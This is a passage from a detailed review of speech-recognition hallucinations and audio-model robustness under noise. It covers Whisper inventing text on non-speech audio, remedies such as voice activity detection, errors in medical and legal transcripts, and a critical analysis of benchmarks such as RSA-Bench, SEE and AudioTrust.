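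Even with the filter, Whisper-large-v3 wrote text for 76% of the city sounds in another collection, UrbanSound8K, compared with 12% for the much smaller Whisper-small. The filter uses a no-speech probability from the same decoder that writes the text, so it isn't an independent check.

The failure rate also depends on how the recordings were prepared. Zolkepli searched several collections for clear failures, meaning long loops or words where a speech detector found no voice. In AudioSet, 54.7% of clips contained such failures. In GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos, only 0.41% did, because its makers had already removed the parts without speech. A developer who tests a recogniser only on trimmed clips could easily conclude that the problem is rare.

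Zolkepli also reports that Whisper-large-v3 wrote words for all 4,421 clips in a set of real recordings without speech. This figure needs more caution, because most of the clips were chosen because they had made this same model fail, which almost guaranteed a rate near 100%.

### Cutting out the gaps or deleting the phrases

An obvious remedy is to remove the parts without speech before Whisper transcribes the recording. Voice activity detection (VAD) uses a separate program to mark where someone is talking, so that the rest can be cut. Barański and colleagues compared two such detectors, WebRTC and SileroVAD, with changing one of Whisper's own settings and with cleaning up the finished transcript. They used new sounds but otherwise prepared the recordings much as before.

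| Remedy | Detected hallucinations | WER, sound beside the speech | WER, sound also under the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Whisper setting that skips silences over 20 s | 14.6% | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| WebRTC | 12.5% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| SileroVAD | 0.2% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| SileroVAD, loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

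(The second column is for sound beside the speech.)

SileroVAD lowered WER from 104.8% to 8.0%. The initial WER was so high because a minority of transcripts had very high error rates. If the other 79% were close to correct, those with a detected hallucination must have averaged a WER of nearly 500%, which suggests long loops. The remaining 8.0% is still a loss of accuracy if Whisper could transcribe the speech correctly on its own, as in the earlier tests. These errors could come from words that the detector cut off, undetected hallucinations, or ordinary mistakes.

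The 0.0% for the phrase list overstates how well the remedy works. The team counted a transcript as hallucinated if it contained a loop or a phrase from their list, and the remedy deletes loops and those same phrases, so the count has to fall to zero. WER is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the list did well, but SileroVAD did better.

The team also left many hallucinations off the list to avoid deleting real speech. It included only phrases that are unusual in ordinary English and that Whisper produced more than four times, so the list omits "Thank you", the most common hallucination. In the large test, everyday phrases that the team excluded make up at least 39% of the outputs, and texts that occurred only once make up another 33%. At most 28% of the outputs can therefore match an entry on the list exactly, although the software also finds listed phrases inside longer texts.

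Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tried both approaches on audio without speech. Their phrase list reduced the hallucination rate only from 44.25% to 38.75% on one collection and from 76.08% to 75.41% on another, but it was a weak version of the remedy because they built it from just 1,200 clips instead of using the published list. Voice activity detection lowered the average rate across three collections from about 47% to 5.24%. The system they used for this also made fewer errors than plain Whisper on audiobooks.

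The case for voice activity detection is fairly strong, at least when the noise is mild. The tests at 9 dB don't show whether a detector can still find speech when the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

Barański and colleagues found that denoising the recording didn't reduce hallucinations. Another attempted fix, making Whisper keep five candidate transcripts at each step instead of one, raised the detected rate from 19.5% to 28.2% and made phrases from the list more common. If stock phrases are highly probable as text, a wider search is more likely to find them, which could explain the increase.

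Changing the model can also reduce hallucinations. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that extra training cut hallucinations on non-speech audio by more than 80%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues lowered the hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting Whisper's internal activations.

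But training a recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included audio without speech. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, against 89.9% for Whisper-large-v3. But when a synthetic voice spoke phrases such as "thank you for watching", the Malay model recovered only 41.1% of them, while Whisper-large-v3 recovered 69.8%. The Malay model also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips containing a repeated word or phrase.

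Zolkepli trained models on both silence with an empty transcript and the same stock phrases spoken aloud. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech. Its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

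### Noise, altered voices and unfamiliar settings

Atwany and colleagues measured the hallucination error rate (HER) of 20 models on recordings with speech, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used up to 1,000 recordings from each of several settings. The table gives HER for four of the models, with WER in brackets, both in percent. Qwen2-Audio is an audio language model from Alibaba.

| Recordings | Whisper-large-v3 | Whisper-tiny | Wav2Vec2 | Qwen2-Audio |
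|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 0.3 (2.2) | 1.7 (7.6) | 0.0 (6.5) | 0.7 (2.0) |
| Audiobooks with noise | 0.4 (2.6) | 7.1 (10.8) | 0.6 (9.0) | 1.3 (2.3) |
| Mock medical consultations | 4.5 (19.2) | 16.8 (32.8) | 13.7 (47.9) | 22.8 (25.5) |
| Meetings | 10.1 (23.4) | 26.3 (40.3) | 22.7 (53.0) | 14.9 (35.7) |
| Supreme Court speech | 15.4 (18.8) | 31.6 (38.6) | 14.8 (32.6) | 37.1 (35.3) |
| Phone recordings at home | 15.8 (32.4) | 41.9 (122.1) | 18.6 (64.0) | 15.6 (36.3) |
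| Air traffic control | 17.6 (65.3) | 63.9 (110.3) | 19.6 (63.0) | 35.7 (44.8) |

Switching from audiobooks to recordings of meetings or a courtroom raised Whisper-large-v3's hallucination error rate (HER) far more than adding noise to the audiobooks did. The noise caused only about one extra hallucination per 1,000 recordings. It had a much larger effect on Whisper-tiny, which has about a fortieth of the parameters, raising its HER from 1.7% to 7.1%.

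Atwany and colleagues also measured how far each setting is from audiobooks by comparing the models' average internal representations of each. This distance correlated strongly with the rise in HER, at 0.91. Unfamiliar settings differ from audiobooks in several ways, such as accent, vocabulary, microphone and background noise, so the correlation doesn't show which of these raises HER.

In a separate test, the team altered 1,000 recordings by adding quiet white noise, changing the speed by up to 10%, or shifting the pitch by up to two semitones. For Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual model from Meta, the changes in speed and pitch raised both WER and HER by about 242%, to roughly 3.4 times their original level. White noise raised them by about 142%. We can't conclude from this that pitch matters more than noise, because the team describes the noise only as low in amplitude and gives no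 SNR. Software that stretches or shifts speech can also smear it slightly, which may explain some of the effect. The increase is still strikingly large, given that a listener would have little trouble with a voice that is 10% faster.

The results for Wav2Vec2 don't fully fit the idea that invented text comes from a model's knowledge of language. Wav2Vec2 has no language model to supply missing words, yet its HER in meetings was more than twice that of Whisper-large-v3. Part of the difference may come from the judge, which didn't have the audio and could easily have labelled badly garbled words as invented. Relative to WER, Wav2Vec2's HER was about the same as Whisper's in meetings and lower on the home recordings.

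Qwen2-Audio shows the opposite pattern in the medical consultations. Its WER was only about six points higher than Whisper-large-v3's, but its HER was five times as high. The judge was much more likely to find that its mistakes had changed the meaning.

### Invented sentences in real conversations

The best-known evidence from real recordings dates from April and May 2023, when Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short pieces of recorded interviews through OpenAI's Whisper service for *Careless Whisper* (2024). Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team ran each piece twice, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next while text based on the speech stays mostly the same. They then looked for passages that differed between the two transcripts and checked them by hand.

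They found hallucinations in 187 pieces, or 1.4%. A piece counted if either of its two runs contained a hallucination, so the rate for a single transcript was about 1.2%. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the method misses any hallucination that was identical in both runs.

Most of the invented passages followed a fairly accurate transcript of what the speaker had said. One person described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript continued with "he killed a number of people". Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. These contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; made-up names, relationships or illnesses; or text that falsely suggested an authoritative source, such as a link to a website. More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described similar problems in a later Associated Press report, carried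 by Fortune (2024).

Hallucinations were more common for speakers with aphasia, at 1.7% against 1.2% for the others. These speakers also paused much more, with no detectable voice for 41% of the recording time, compared with 15% for the others. This fits the experiments with added silence, but pauses can't fully explain the difference. Within the aphasia group, recordings that led to hallucinations had only slightly more time without speech than the rest, 42.4% against 40.6%.

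By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, only 12 of the 187 pieces still produced a hallucination. Koenecke and colleagues also ran all 187 pieces through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable problem, so they concluded that hallucination was specific to OpenAI. But the test favoured the other services, because the researchers had selected pieces on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser might fail on different ones.

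Later work shows that the problem is wider. In *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues tested seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on real earnings calls. All seven hallucinated, in between 21.4% and 43.8% of the segments tested. These aren't everyday rates, because the team had picked 3,611 difficult segments out of 57,390. But errors were marked in Whisper-large-v3's transcripts of 858 difficult segments, which is at least 1.5% of the whole collection.

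All seven recognisers produced the same short phrases, such as "okay" and "thank you", and loops were rare. GPT-4o mini still rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations as severe, even for the models that mostly added harmless words. The share was above 38% for Whisper-large-v2 and two of the Nvidia models.

Newer systems still write words that nobody said. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, not the Whisper model, includes a test on recordings that contain only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system, which is trained to detect when the signal is uncertain, wrote text for 4.5%.

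Zolkepli suggests that the fault persists partly because developers often train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out its hallucinations. The training data then contains almost no audio whose correct transcript is empty, so the new model may never learn to write nothing. The argument is plausible, but the evidence that new models inherit the fault is mixed. In Atwany and colleagues' results, a smaller model trained on the output of Whisper-large-v2 had a lower HER than the original on meetings (11.2% against 15.8%) but a higher one on air traffic control (29.6% against 19.6%).

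### Errors in medical and legal records

*AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes a Michigan criminal case in which an AI transcript of a police interview had the suspect saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." The judge listened to the recording and found that he had actually asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" The difference mattered because, under US law, a suspect has to ask for a lawyer unambiguously. No court reporter had checked the transcript. The error was probably a mishearing, since "but" and "do" are both short, unstressed words and the rest of the sentence matches the recording.

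In medicine, most recent reports concern AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patient organisation, found both kinds of error. Twenty-seven such products were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter.

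It is often unclear whether the speech recogniser caused such an error, because a scribe usually produces a transcript and then has a language model summarise it. Either step can introduce a false statement. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In one scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace instead, but the scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. Both remarks were in the conversation, so even a perfect transcript could have led to the same false note.

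## How much do models lose under noise, and on which tasks?

Most of the evidence so far concerns transcripts. But people also ask audio language models to answer questions, do sums or carry out spoken requests, and noise harms some of these tasks more than others. In the broadest comparison, *RSA-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on six tasks with four kinds of background sound. Their results don't fit well with their main conclusion, that perception holds up under noise while reasoning collapses.

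### Six tasks and four scenes

Three of the tasks count as perception in the paper: transcribing audiobooks, recognising a speaker's gender and recognising a speaker's emotion. The other three count as reasoning: spoken arithmetic, questions about a spoken passage, and spoken instructions. The team mixed each clean recording with one, two, three or four sounds from a single scene:

- Classroom: a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking
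- Pasture: cows, dogs, hens and sheep
- Extreme weather: heavy rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes
- Outdoors: children playing, birdsong, a stream and footsteps on grass

Every recording therefore exists in 16 noisy versions and one clean one, which makes more than 100,000 samples in total.

Transcripts are scored by word error rate (WER), and an arithmetic answer has to match the correct number exactly. For the other four tasks, GPT-4o mini compares the model's answer with a reference and rates it from 0 to 5, which the paper converts to a percentage. These different scoring methods make the tasks hard to compare directly. For example, one model got 2 out of 5 for answering half of a two-part question about viruses, while another got no credit for answering 0.83 to an arithmetic question when the correct answer was 0.84.

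The arithmetic scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that there were 100 questions. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which could explain small differences between models but not the large drops.

### Losses outdoors

The outdoor scene reduced performance the most. The table shows results, in percent, for four of the models on clean audio, with one outdoor sound, and with four outdoor sounds. MERaLiON is a model from Singapore, and Step-Audio 2 is from the Chinese company StepFun.

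| Task | Qwen3-Omni | Step-Audio 2 | MERaLiON | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER, lower is better) | 1.7 → 5.7 → 557.2 | 3.9 → 7.6 → 66.7 | 2.3 → 11.6 → 76.0 | 50.0 → 64.7 → 118.4 |
| Gender | 95.9 → 92.5 → 88.9 | 87.0 → 86.0 → 77.2 | 85.3 → 83.0 → 76.5 | no score |
| Emotion | 47.2 → 34.1 → 34.1 | 56.8 → 38.7 → 36.8 | 52.6 → 52.6 → 45.4 | 30.6 → 5.7 → 0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 91 → 63 → 5 | 75 → 47 → 6 | 74 → 46 → 3 | 93 → 49 → 3 |
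| Questions about a passage | 81.0 → 80.8 → 73.5 | 81.4 → 79.3 → 61.3 | 80.7 → 80.3 → 71.1 | 86.6 → 86.2 → 79.2 |
| Instructions | 82.6 → 70.2 → 17.8 | 58.2 → 51.6 → 9.8 | 71.0 → 67.4 → 17.2 | 78.2 → 76.0 → 6.4 |

Four outdoor sounds lowered scores by an average of about 11 points on gender, 14 on questions about a passage, 26 on emotion, 49 on instructions and 64 on arithmetic, across ten or eleven models depending on the task. Just one sound lowered Qwen3-Omni's arithmetic score by 28 points and GPT-4o-Audio's by 44.

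The scene matters about as much as the number of sounds. With three sounds, all eleven models had their lowest WER in the classroom and their highest outdoors:

| Scene, three sounds | Qwen3-Omni, WER | Qwen3-Omni, arithmetic | Step-Audio 2, WER | Step-Audio 2, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 4.8 | 72 | 8.7 | 50 |
| Pasture | 10.6 | 44 | 14.1 | 30 |
| Extreme weather | 43.2 | 29 | 25.7 | 14 |
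| Outdoors | 259.6 | 18 | 34.5 | 12 |

Emotion recognition doesn't follow this order. Five of the eleven models did worst on it with pasture noise, perhaps because a bark or a bleat can sound distressed.

### How a transcript gets a WER above 100%

The paper's examples suggest that a model may abandon the task or fail to stop writing, so Qwen3-Omni's word error rate of 557% may not mean that it completely failed to recognise speech.

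In one recording, the speaker reads the line "Why fades the lotus of the water". The model had instructions to transcribe it. Instead it answered the question and explained that the fading lotus is a metaphor for fleeting beauty. It had clearly recognised most of the line. The correct transcript has seven words, of which the model left out two, and it added fourteen of its own:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{2 + 14}{7} = 229\%$$

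The other example is a repetition loop. The speaker read a 14-word sentence about the modern organization of industry. The model got the first six words right, ending with "works", and then wrote "works" about two dozen more times. Eight of these replace the remaining words and sixteen are extra, so the WER is 24/14, or 171%.

A few long loops can dominate the average WER. Suppose 90 of 100 transcripts are perfect, and the other ten each run to 1,000 words for a 20-word sentence. Each loop then has a WER of about 5,000%, which brings the average to about 500%.

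Something like this probably happened with Qwen3-Omni. With four outdoor sounds, it had the worst WER of all the models tested, but also the best gender score and the second-best score on questions about a passage. If its encoder had lost the speech altogether, those scores should have fallen too. We would learn much more about the model from the share of transcripts with loops, and the WER of the rest, than from the 557% figure.

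On clean audiobooks, GPT-4o-Audio had a WER of 50% and Qwen2.5-Omni 23%, while several other models stayed below 4%. But GPT-4o-Audio also had the highest arithmetic score on clean audio, 93%, which a model that missed every second word could not achieve. Most of its counted errors are presumably remarks around the transcript or other departures from the expected format. The rise in its WER from 50% to 118% therefore mixes recognition errors with a change in how the model responds, and we can't tell how much each contributes.

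### Does reasoning collapse while perception holds?

Zhang and colleagues describe a "perception-cognition gap" that appears in only some tasks. They say models keep their basic recognition abilities under noise but fail at tasks that require thought. Gender recognition and arithmetic fit this pattern. But models lost less on questions about a passage, which count as reasoning, than on emotion recognition, which counts as perception. Transcription also counts as perception, yet with four outdoor sounds every model in the published comparison had a word error rate (WER) of at least 66%. The paper points out that emotion recognition is fragile, but its summary leaves this out.

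The amount of exact detail a task needs is a better predictor of how much noise hurts performance. Telling a man's voice from a woman's takes only one bit of information, and the evidence for it, mainly pitch and timbre, recurs in every vowel. If noise covers half of the recording, the other half is usually enough. One of the arithmetic questions, 660 minus 458, requires much more detail. Its two three-digit numbers carry about 20 bits, the speaker says each number once, and an error in any one digit makes the answer wrong.

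A rough calculation shows how quickly this adds up. In "six hundred sixty minus four hundred fifty-eight", about six words can't be guessed from the rest: "six", "sixty", "minus", "four", "fifty" and "eight". If a model gets each word right with probability 1 − WER, independently of the others, then:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{WER})^6$$

Applied to Qwen3-Omni in the pasture, where loops don't seem to distort its WER, the formula gives:

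| Pasture sounds | WER | Expected arithmetic score | Measured arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 79% | 86% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 66% | 64% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 46% | 44% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 21% | 25% |

The match is surprisingly close for such a crude formula, since the WER comes from audiobooks rather than the arithmetic questions. Step-Audio 2 and Qwen2-Audio fit it about as well, but MERaLiON does 11 to 15 points better than it predicts. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary mishearing is enough to explain most of the loss in arithmetic, without assuming that noise also makes the models worse at reasoning.

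The published examples mostly fit this. Asked for 660 minus 458, one model calculated the area of a circle with a radius of 6 cm and subtracted it from a surface of 25 square decimetres. Each step follows from the one before, but they answer a different question. The one exception is the model that answered 0.83, which had both numbers right (33.4 and 32.56) but subtracted them incorrectly. Models make such mistakes on clean audio too, so noise may not have caused this one.

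Models lose the least on questions about a passage. The answer is often a single name or date, the rest of the passage provides context, and in the published examples the question is written text. A model could also answer some questions from general knowledge, without any recording. For example, one asks whose English Bible translation the Luther Bible influenced, and the answer is William Tyndale's. GPT-4o-Audio's results suggest that these questions don't depend much on the exact words. With four pasture sounds, its WER was 100%, but it scored 86.0% on the questions, compared with 86.6% on clean audio. A small loss on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model understands noisy speech.

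### Emotion recognition and the level of chance

For emotion, adding one outdoor sound lowered the models' scores by 20 points on average, and adding three more lowered them by only another 5. The need for exact detail doesn't explain these results, because the reference answers in the published examples are as coarse as "positive" or "negative". If noise were gradually covering the evidence, the loss should keep growing as sounds are added, as it does in arithmetic.

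Emotion scores can also fall when models still transcribe the words almost as accurately. A single classroom sound cut Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion score from 52.9% to 26.9%, while its WER rose by less than a point. Models may be mistaking the mood of the background for the mood of the speaker. One model described a speaker as playful and affectionate, citing the "whimsical" sound of a bird that the researchers had added. The judge gave this answer full marks because the reference answer happened to be "positive". MERaLiON's score did not fall with one outdoor sound, so the noisy recordings must still contain enough evidence for the task.

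GPT-4o-Audio scored 0.2% for a different reason, probably because it declined to answer. Guessing between positive and negative would have scored far higher, and the judge is instructed to give a zero for replies such as "unable to answer". With four sounds on top of the speech, declining may well be the most useful reply. *RSA-Bench* scores it the same as a confident mistake, so the benchmark can't reward a model for recognising that a recording is too noisy.

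Gender recognition scores also need to be compared with chance. Guessing gives about 50%, so only the part of the score above that reflects skill. Qwen3-Omni fell from 46 points above chance to 39 with four outdoor sounds. SALMONN, an older model, fell from 32 to 10, losing about 70% of its skill on the task that is supposedly least affected by noise. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 39% on clean audio, which is below chance and again suggests that the judge was marking answers down for their form.

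Arithmetic scores can be too low on clean speech to fall much under noise. Phi-4 had the lowest WER of any model on clean speech, 1.7%, but answered only 3% of the clean arithmetic questions correctly. Outdoor noise lowered that score by only 2 points, the smallest arithmetic drop in the benchmark, but this doesn't show that Phi-4 is robust to noise.

SALMONN's score for following spoken instructions fell only from 58.4% on clean audio to 54.6% with four outdoor sounds, while its WER rose to 509% and its arithmetic score fell to zero. This is hard to explain, because a model can't carry out a request it couldn't make out. Perhaps the judge gave partial credit for vague answers, in which case the other models' instruction scores may also be too high.

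### How loud was the noise?

The number of sounds isn't a measure of loudness, and the paper is unclear about how the two are related. Its method would make every sound as loud as the speech, giving signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from 0 dB with one sound to about -6 dB with four. But it also fixes the scaling factor at 1, which would leave the sounds at their recorded levels. In that case, one sound at half the level of the speech would give an SNR of 6 dB, and one at twice the level would give -6 dB. Both recordings would count as "one sound" despite differing by 12 dB, which is twice the difference between one sound and four when every sound is as loud as the speech.

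The remark about the scaling factor may just be a clumsy way of saying that the ratio of speech to noise is 1. The paper also describes its SNR range as comparable to those of WHAM! and LibriMix, two standard collections of noisy speech, which would make little sense if the levels hadn't been controlled. But the results neither confirm nor rule out this reading.

The ambiguity most affects the comparison between scenes. A recording of coughs or keystrokes is mostly quiet, so if the team left sounds at their original level, the classroom may have been easier because it had less noise. If they equalised average power, the keystrokes were as powerful as the rain, but all of that power came in short bursts with nearly clean speech in between. Either case could explain why the classroom was easier, but only in the second would the result be evidence about the type of sound.

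### Why voices might do more harm than typing or rain

Zhang and colleagues attribute the outdoor results to the children. In the abstract published with the July 2026 conference version, they go further and describe voice-like sounds as significantly more destructive than mechanical noise.

The mechanism is plausible because a keystroke may hide a consonant but rarely a whole word, and the context usually makes up for what is missing. Rain is continuous, but it changes little from one moment to the next, so a model can in principle learn to discount it.

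A child's shout has the same kind of structure as the speech the model is supposed to follow, with vowels, syllables and a pitch that rises and falls. An encoder that has learned to extract speech will extract the shout as well, and a single column of the spectrogram doesn't show which voice is which. Researchers on human hearing distinguish energetic masking, where noise physically covers a sound, from informational masking, where both sounds are audible but the listener can't tell which parts belong together. Background voices can cause both kinds of masking.

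The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the abstract suggests. The stream in the outdoor scene is as continuous as rain and could harm performance about as much. The only mechanical sounds in the benchmark are a clock and a keyboard, with no engines or traffic. The existing recordings allow a proper test, because those with one outdoor sound contain either children, birds, a stream or footsteps. Separate scores for these four groups would show which sound harms performance, but the paper reports only their average.

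*SEE*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different but overlapping team), did compare single types of noise at a fixed SNR, and voices weren't clearly the worst. The team added noise to multiple-choice questions about speech, music and everyday sounds, then measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without noise, rather than its accuracy. At -10 dB, Qwen2.5-Omni's agreement was 67.9% with traffic, 69.7% with a crowd, 73.5% with machinery and 74.8% with white noise. With 900 questions per type, the gap between traffic and crowd is within the margin of error.

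The explanation could still be correct despite this. In a large crowd, voices blend into a steady murmur, which should be less confusing than the voices of two or three children nearby. Also, two thirds of the questions weren't about speech, so competing speech had less to interfere with.

### Where the decline begins

*RSA-Bench* has no mild noise, at least if its sounds are as loud as the speech. *SEE* covers a much wider range, from 30 dB, where noise is barely noticeable, to -10 dB. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o and Step-Audio 2 mini at seven levels, with 300 questions in each of the three subject areas and 100 recordings to transcribe.

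Agreement fell steadily as the noise grew, and the fall became steeper below about 10 dB. Below that level the loss exceeded 10%. At -10 dB with white noise, agreement on the multiple-choice questions was between 70.7% and 84.3%, depending on the model and subject:

| Agreement at -10 dB | Speech | Everyday sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o | 79.7% | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
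| Step-Audio 2 mini | 73.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |

The turning point is only approximate, because the nearest levels tested were 20 dB and 5 dB. It makes physical sense, because quiet consonants can easily be 10 dB weaker than the speech as a whole, so noise begins to mask them at roughly this level. Barański and colleagues tested background sound at 9 dB, just at the edge of the steep part, and found that it hardly changed Whisper's hallucination rate when it ran underneath the speech.

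If one sound in *RSA-Bench* means 0 dB, even its mildest condition is well below the turning point. This would help explain why a single outdoor sound already reduced arithmetic performance so much. It would also limit what we can learn from the benchmark about how models perform in a fairly quiet office or living room.

The agreement figures look far better than the arithmetic scores at similar or lower noise levels, but agreement doesn't measure correctness. With four answer options, two unrelated guesses match a quarter of the time. The paper describes the fall at -10 dB as "up to 25%", but the lowest figure in its table corresponds to a fall of 29 points.

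### Other sources of interference

*RSA-Bench* and *SEE* both add everyday noise to clean recordings. In *AudioTrust*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on a wider mix of problems: background conversation, several people speaking, environmental sounds, other noise, poor audio quality and adversarial distortions. They added the interference to spoken reasoning questions, with 40 samples per category. GPT-4o and Qwen3 then rated the answers out of 10.

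| Average over 14 models | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Background conversation | 7.14 | 7.45 |
| Noise | 6.93 | 6.24 |
| Poor audio quality | 6.91 | 6.16 |
| Environmental sounds | 6.88 | 7.07 |
| Adversarial distortion | 6.63 | 4.98 |
| Several speakers | 5.82 | 7.17 |

Both judges gave models their highest average scores on questions with background conversation, the opposite of what we would expect if voices were the most harmful noise. But the main results include no scores for clean audio, so they don't show how much the noise lowered scores. The questions with background conversation may have been easier.

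The judges' scores differ too much for fine comparisons. The condition with several speakers is the hardest by GPT-4o's scores and the second easiest by Qwen3's. In that condition, the model OpenS2S averaged 2.33 from GPT-4o and 8.92 from Qwen3. Human reviewers also went over the scores, but a gap of this size remained.

Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models are more robust than open ones. Both judges rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro above average in all six categories, which supports this conclusion. The conclusion holds less well for GPT-4o Audio, because the GPT-4o judge rated it below average in three categories, including noise and poor audio quality.

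### Real recordings and newer systems

All of these tests mix noise into recordings artificially. Hume AI's *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, July 2026) instead uses clips from online videos that already had background sound. Of these, 315 had noise such as chatter, traffic or a busy restaurant, and 145 had music. At least three people checked each transcript, and the team then ran about 40 speech recognisers on the clips.

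Music made little difference. The ten best systems had WERs between 2.6% and 4.0% on speech with music, but between 12.5% and 19.5% on speech with noise. The median across all systems was 4.8% with music and 20.5% with noise. CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, had the largest gap, with 7.3% on music and 57.2% on noise.

Ayllon and colleagues explain that chatter contains speech, whereas a recogniser can separate out music fairly easily. That agrees with the argument about children's voices, but some of the fourfold difference probably comes from the speech rather than the background. People add music to videos while editing, often underneath a scripted voice recorded with a good microphone. Speech recorded in the street is affected not only by noise but also by distance, wind and people talking over each other.

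The noise in these clips was milder than in *RSA-Bench*, since the speech was always in the foreground, yet even the best recognisers got at least one word in eight wrong. In *RSA-Bench*, Qwen3-Omni had a WER of only 5.7% with an outdoor sound that was, on the equal-loudness reading, as powerful as the speech. The difference probably arises because *RSA-Bench* starts from audiobooks, where a careful reader speaks clearly into a microphone. Adding noise to such a recording doesn't reproduce what people do in a noisy place, such as raising their voices, turning away or breaking off. Artificial mixtures are useful for comparing conditions, but their error rates may be too low for ordinary speech.

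The models tested in *RSA-Bench*, *SEE* and *AudioTrust* date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems at the end of 2026. Hume's benchmark includes some newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which take in speech and reply aloud. In one of its tests, which simulates a bad telephone line, human listeners judge whether the system still completed the caller's task.

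The published score combines the bad-line test with two others, in which the caller is in a hurry or hostile. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native got 4.02, the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Live got 3.89 and GPT-Realtime-2 got 3.80. These differences are about as large as the variation between the tests that make up the score. The bad-line test also has no matching callers on a good line, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the remaining failure is due to the sound.

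## Does the model use the recording, or guess?

An audio language model can correctly answer some questions about a recording, such as the earlier one about the Luther Bible, without making out anything in it. An answer is grounded if it depends on what is in the recording rather than on the wording of the question or general knowledge. Accuracy on noisy audio doesn't measure grounding, because a correct guess counts the same as an answer based on the recording. A more direct test is to keep the question the same, change the recording, and see which answers change.

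### Swapping the recording

Luo and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Omni as Alibaba released it. They took 1,200 multiple-choice questions with noise at -10 dB and gave the model each one with four different inputs. They kept the answer options and the text generation method the same.

| Audio | Correct answers | Lead of the matching recording, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching noisy recording | 57.3% | |
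| Silence | 55.0% | 2.3 (-0.4 to 5.1) |
| Shuffled: another question's recording | 54.0% | 3.3 (1.6 to 5.1) |
| Random: an unrelated recording | 52.0% | 5.3 (3.2 to 7.6) |

A score of 55% with silence, compared with 25% for random guessing, means the text alone often reveals the answer, or at least makes one option much more likely than the others.

Clean recordings help the model far more than noisy ones. On a set of 3,600 such questions, it got 76.6% right with clean audio. If the 1,200 questions are typical of that set, a clean recording adds about 22 points to the model's accuracy from the text alone, while a recording at -10 dB adds about 2. By this rough estimate, the noise removes nine tenths of the recording's benefit. The loss looks much smaller in the accuracy figures alone, which fall only from 76.6% to 59.3%.

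The interval for the 2.3-point lead over silence includes zero, so the noisy recordings may not have helped on average, but a 5-point benefit also fits the data.

The noisy recordings affected the model's answers. Compared with silence, they corrected 157 wrong answers and made 129 right ones wrong, so almost a quarter of the answers changed between right and wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine.

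Some of the 157 fixes were probably luck. Of the 540 questions the model got wrong with silence, it answered 29% correctly with the matching noisy recording, which Luo and colleagues report was 10 points better than with random audio. Random audio must therefore have "fixed" about 19%, or 103 questions, although it contained nothing relevant. Any change of input makes the model guess again, and some of the new guesses are right. That leaves about 54 questions on which the match between recording and question made the difference. Luo and colleagues warn that such figures are only descriptive, because the model's own errors determined which questions were compared.

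The leads over shuffled and random audio have intervals that exclude zero, which is fairly good evidence that the model got something from the right recording even at -10 dB. But the model also did worse with the wrong recordings than with silence. Wrong audio probably misleads it, so part of the lead over random audio measures that harm and not the usefulness of the right recording. Silence is the fairer comparison. (After Luo and colleagues' own training, the lead over silence was 4 points, with an interval that excludes zero.)

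### What models describe at -20 dB

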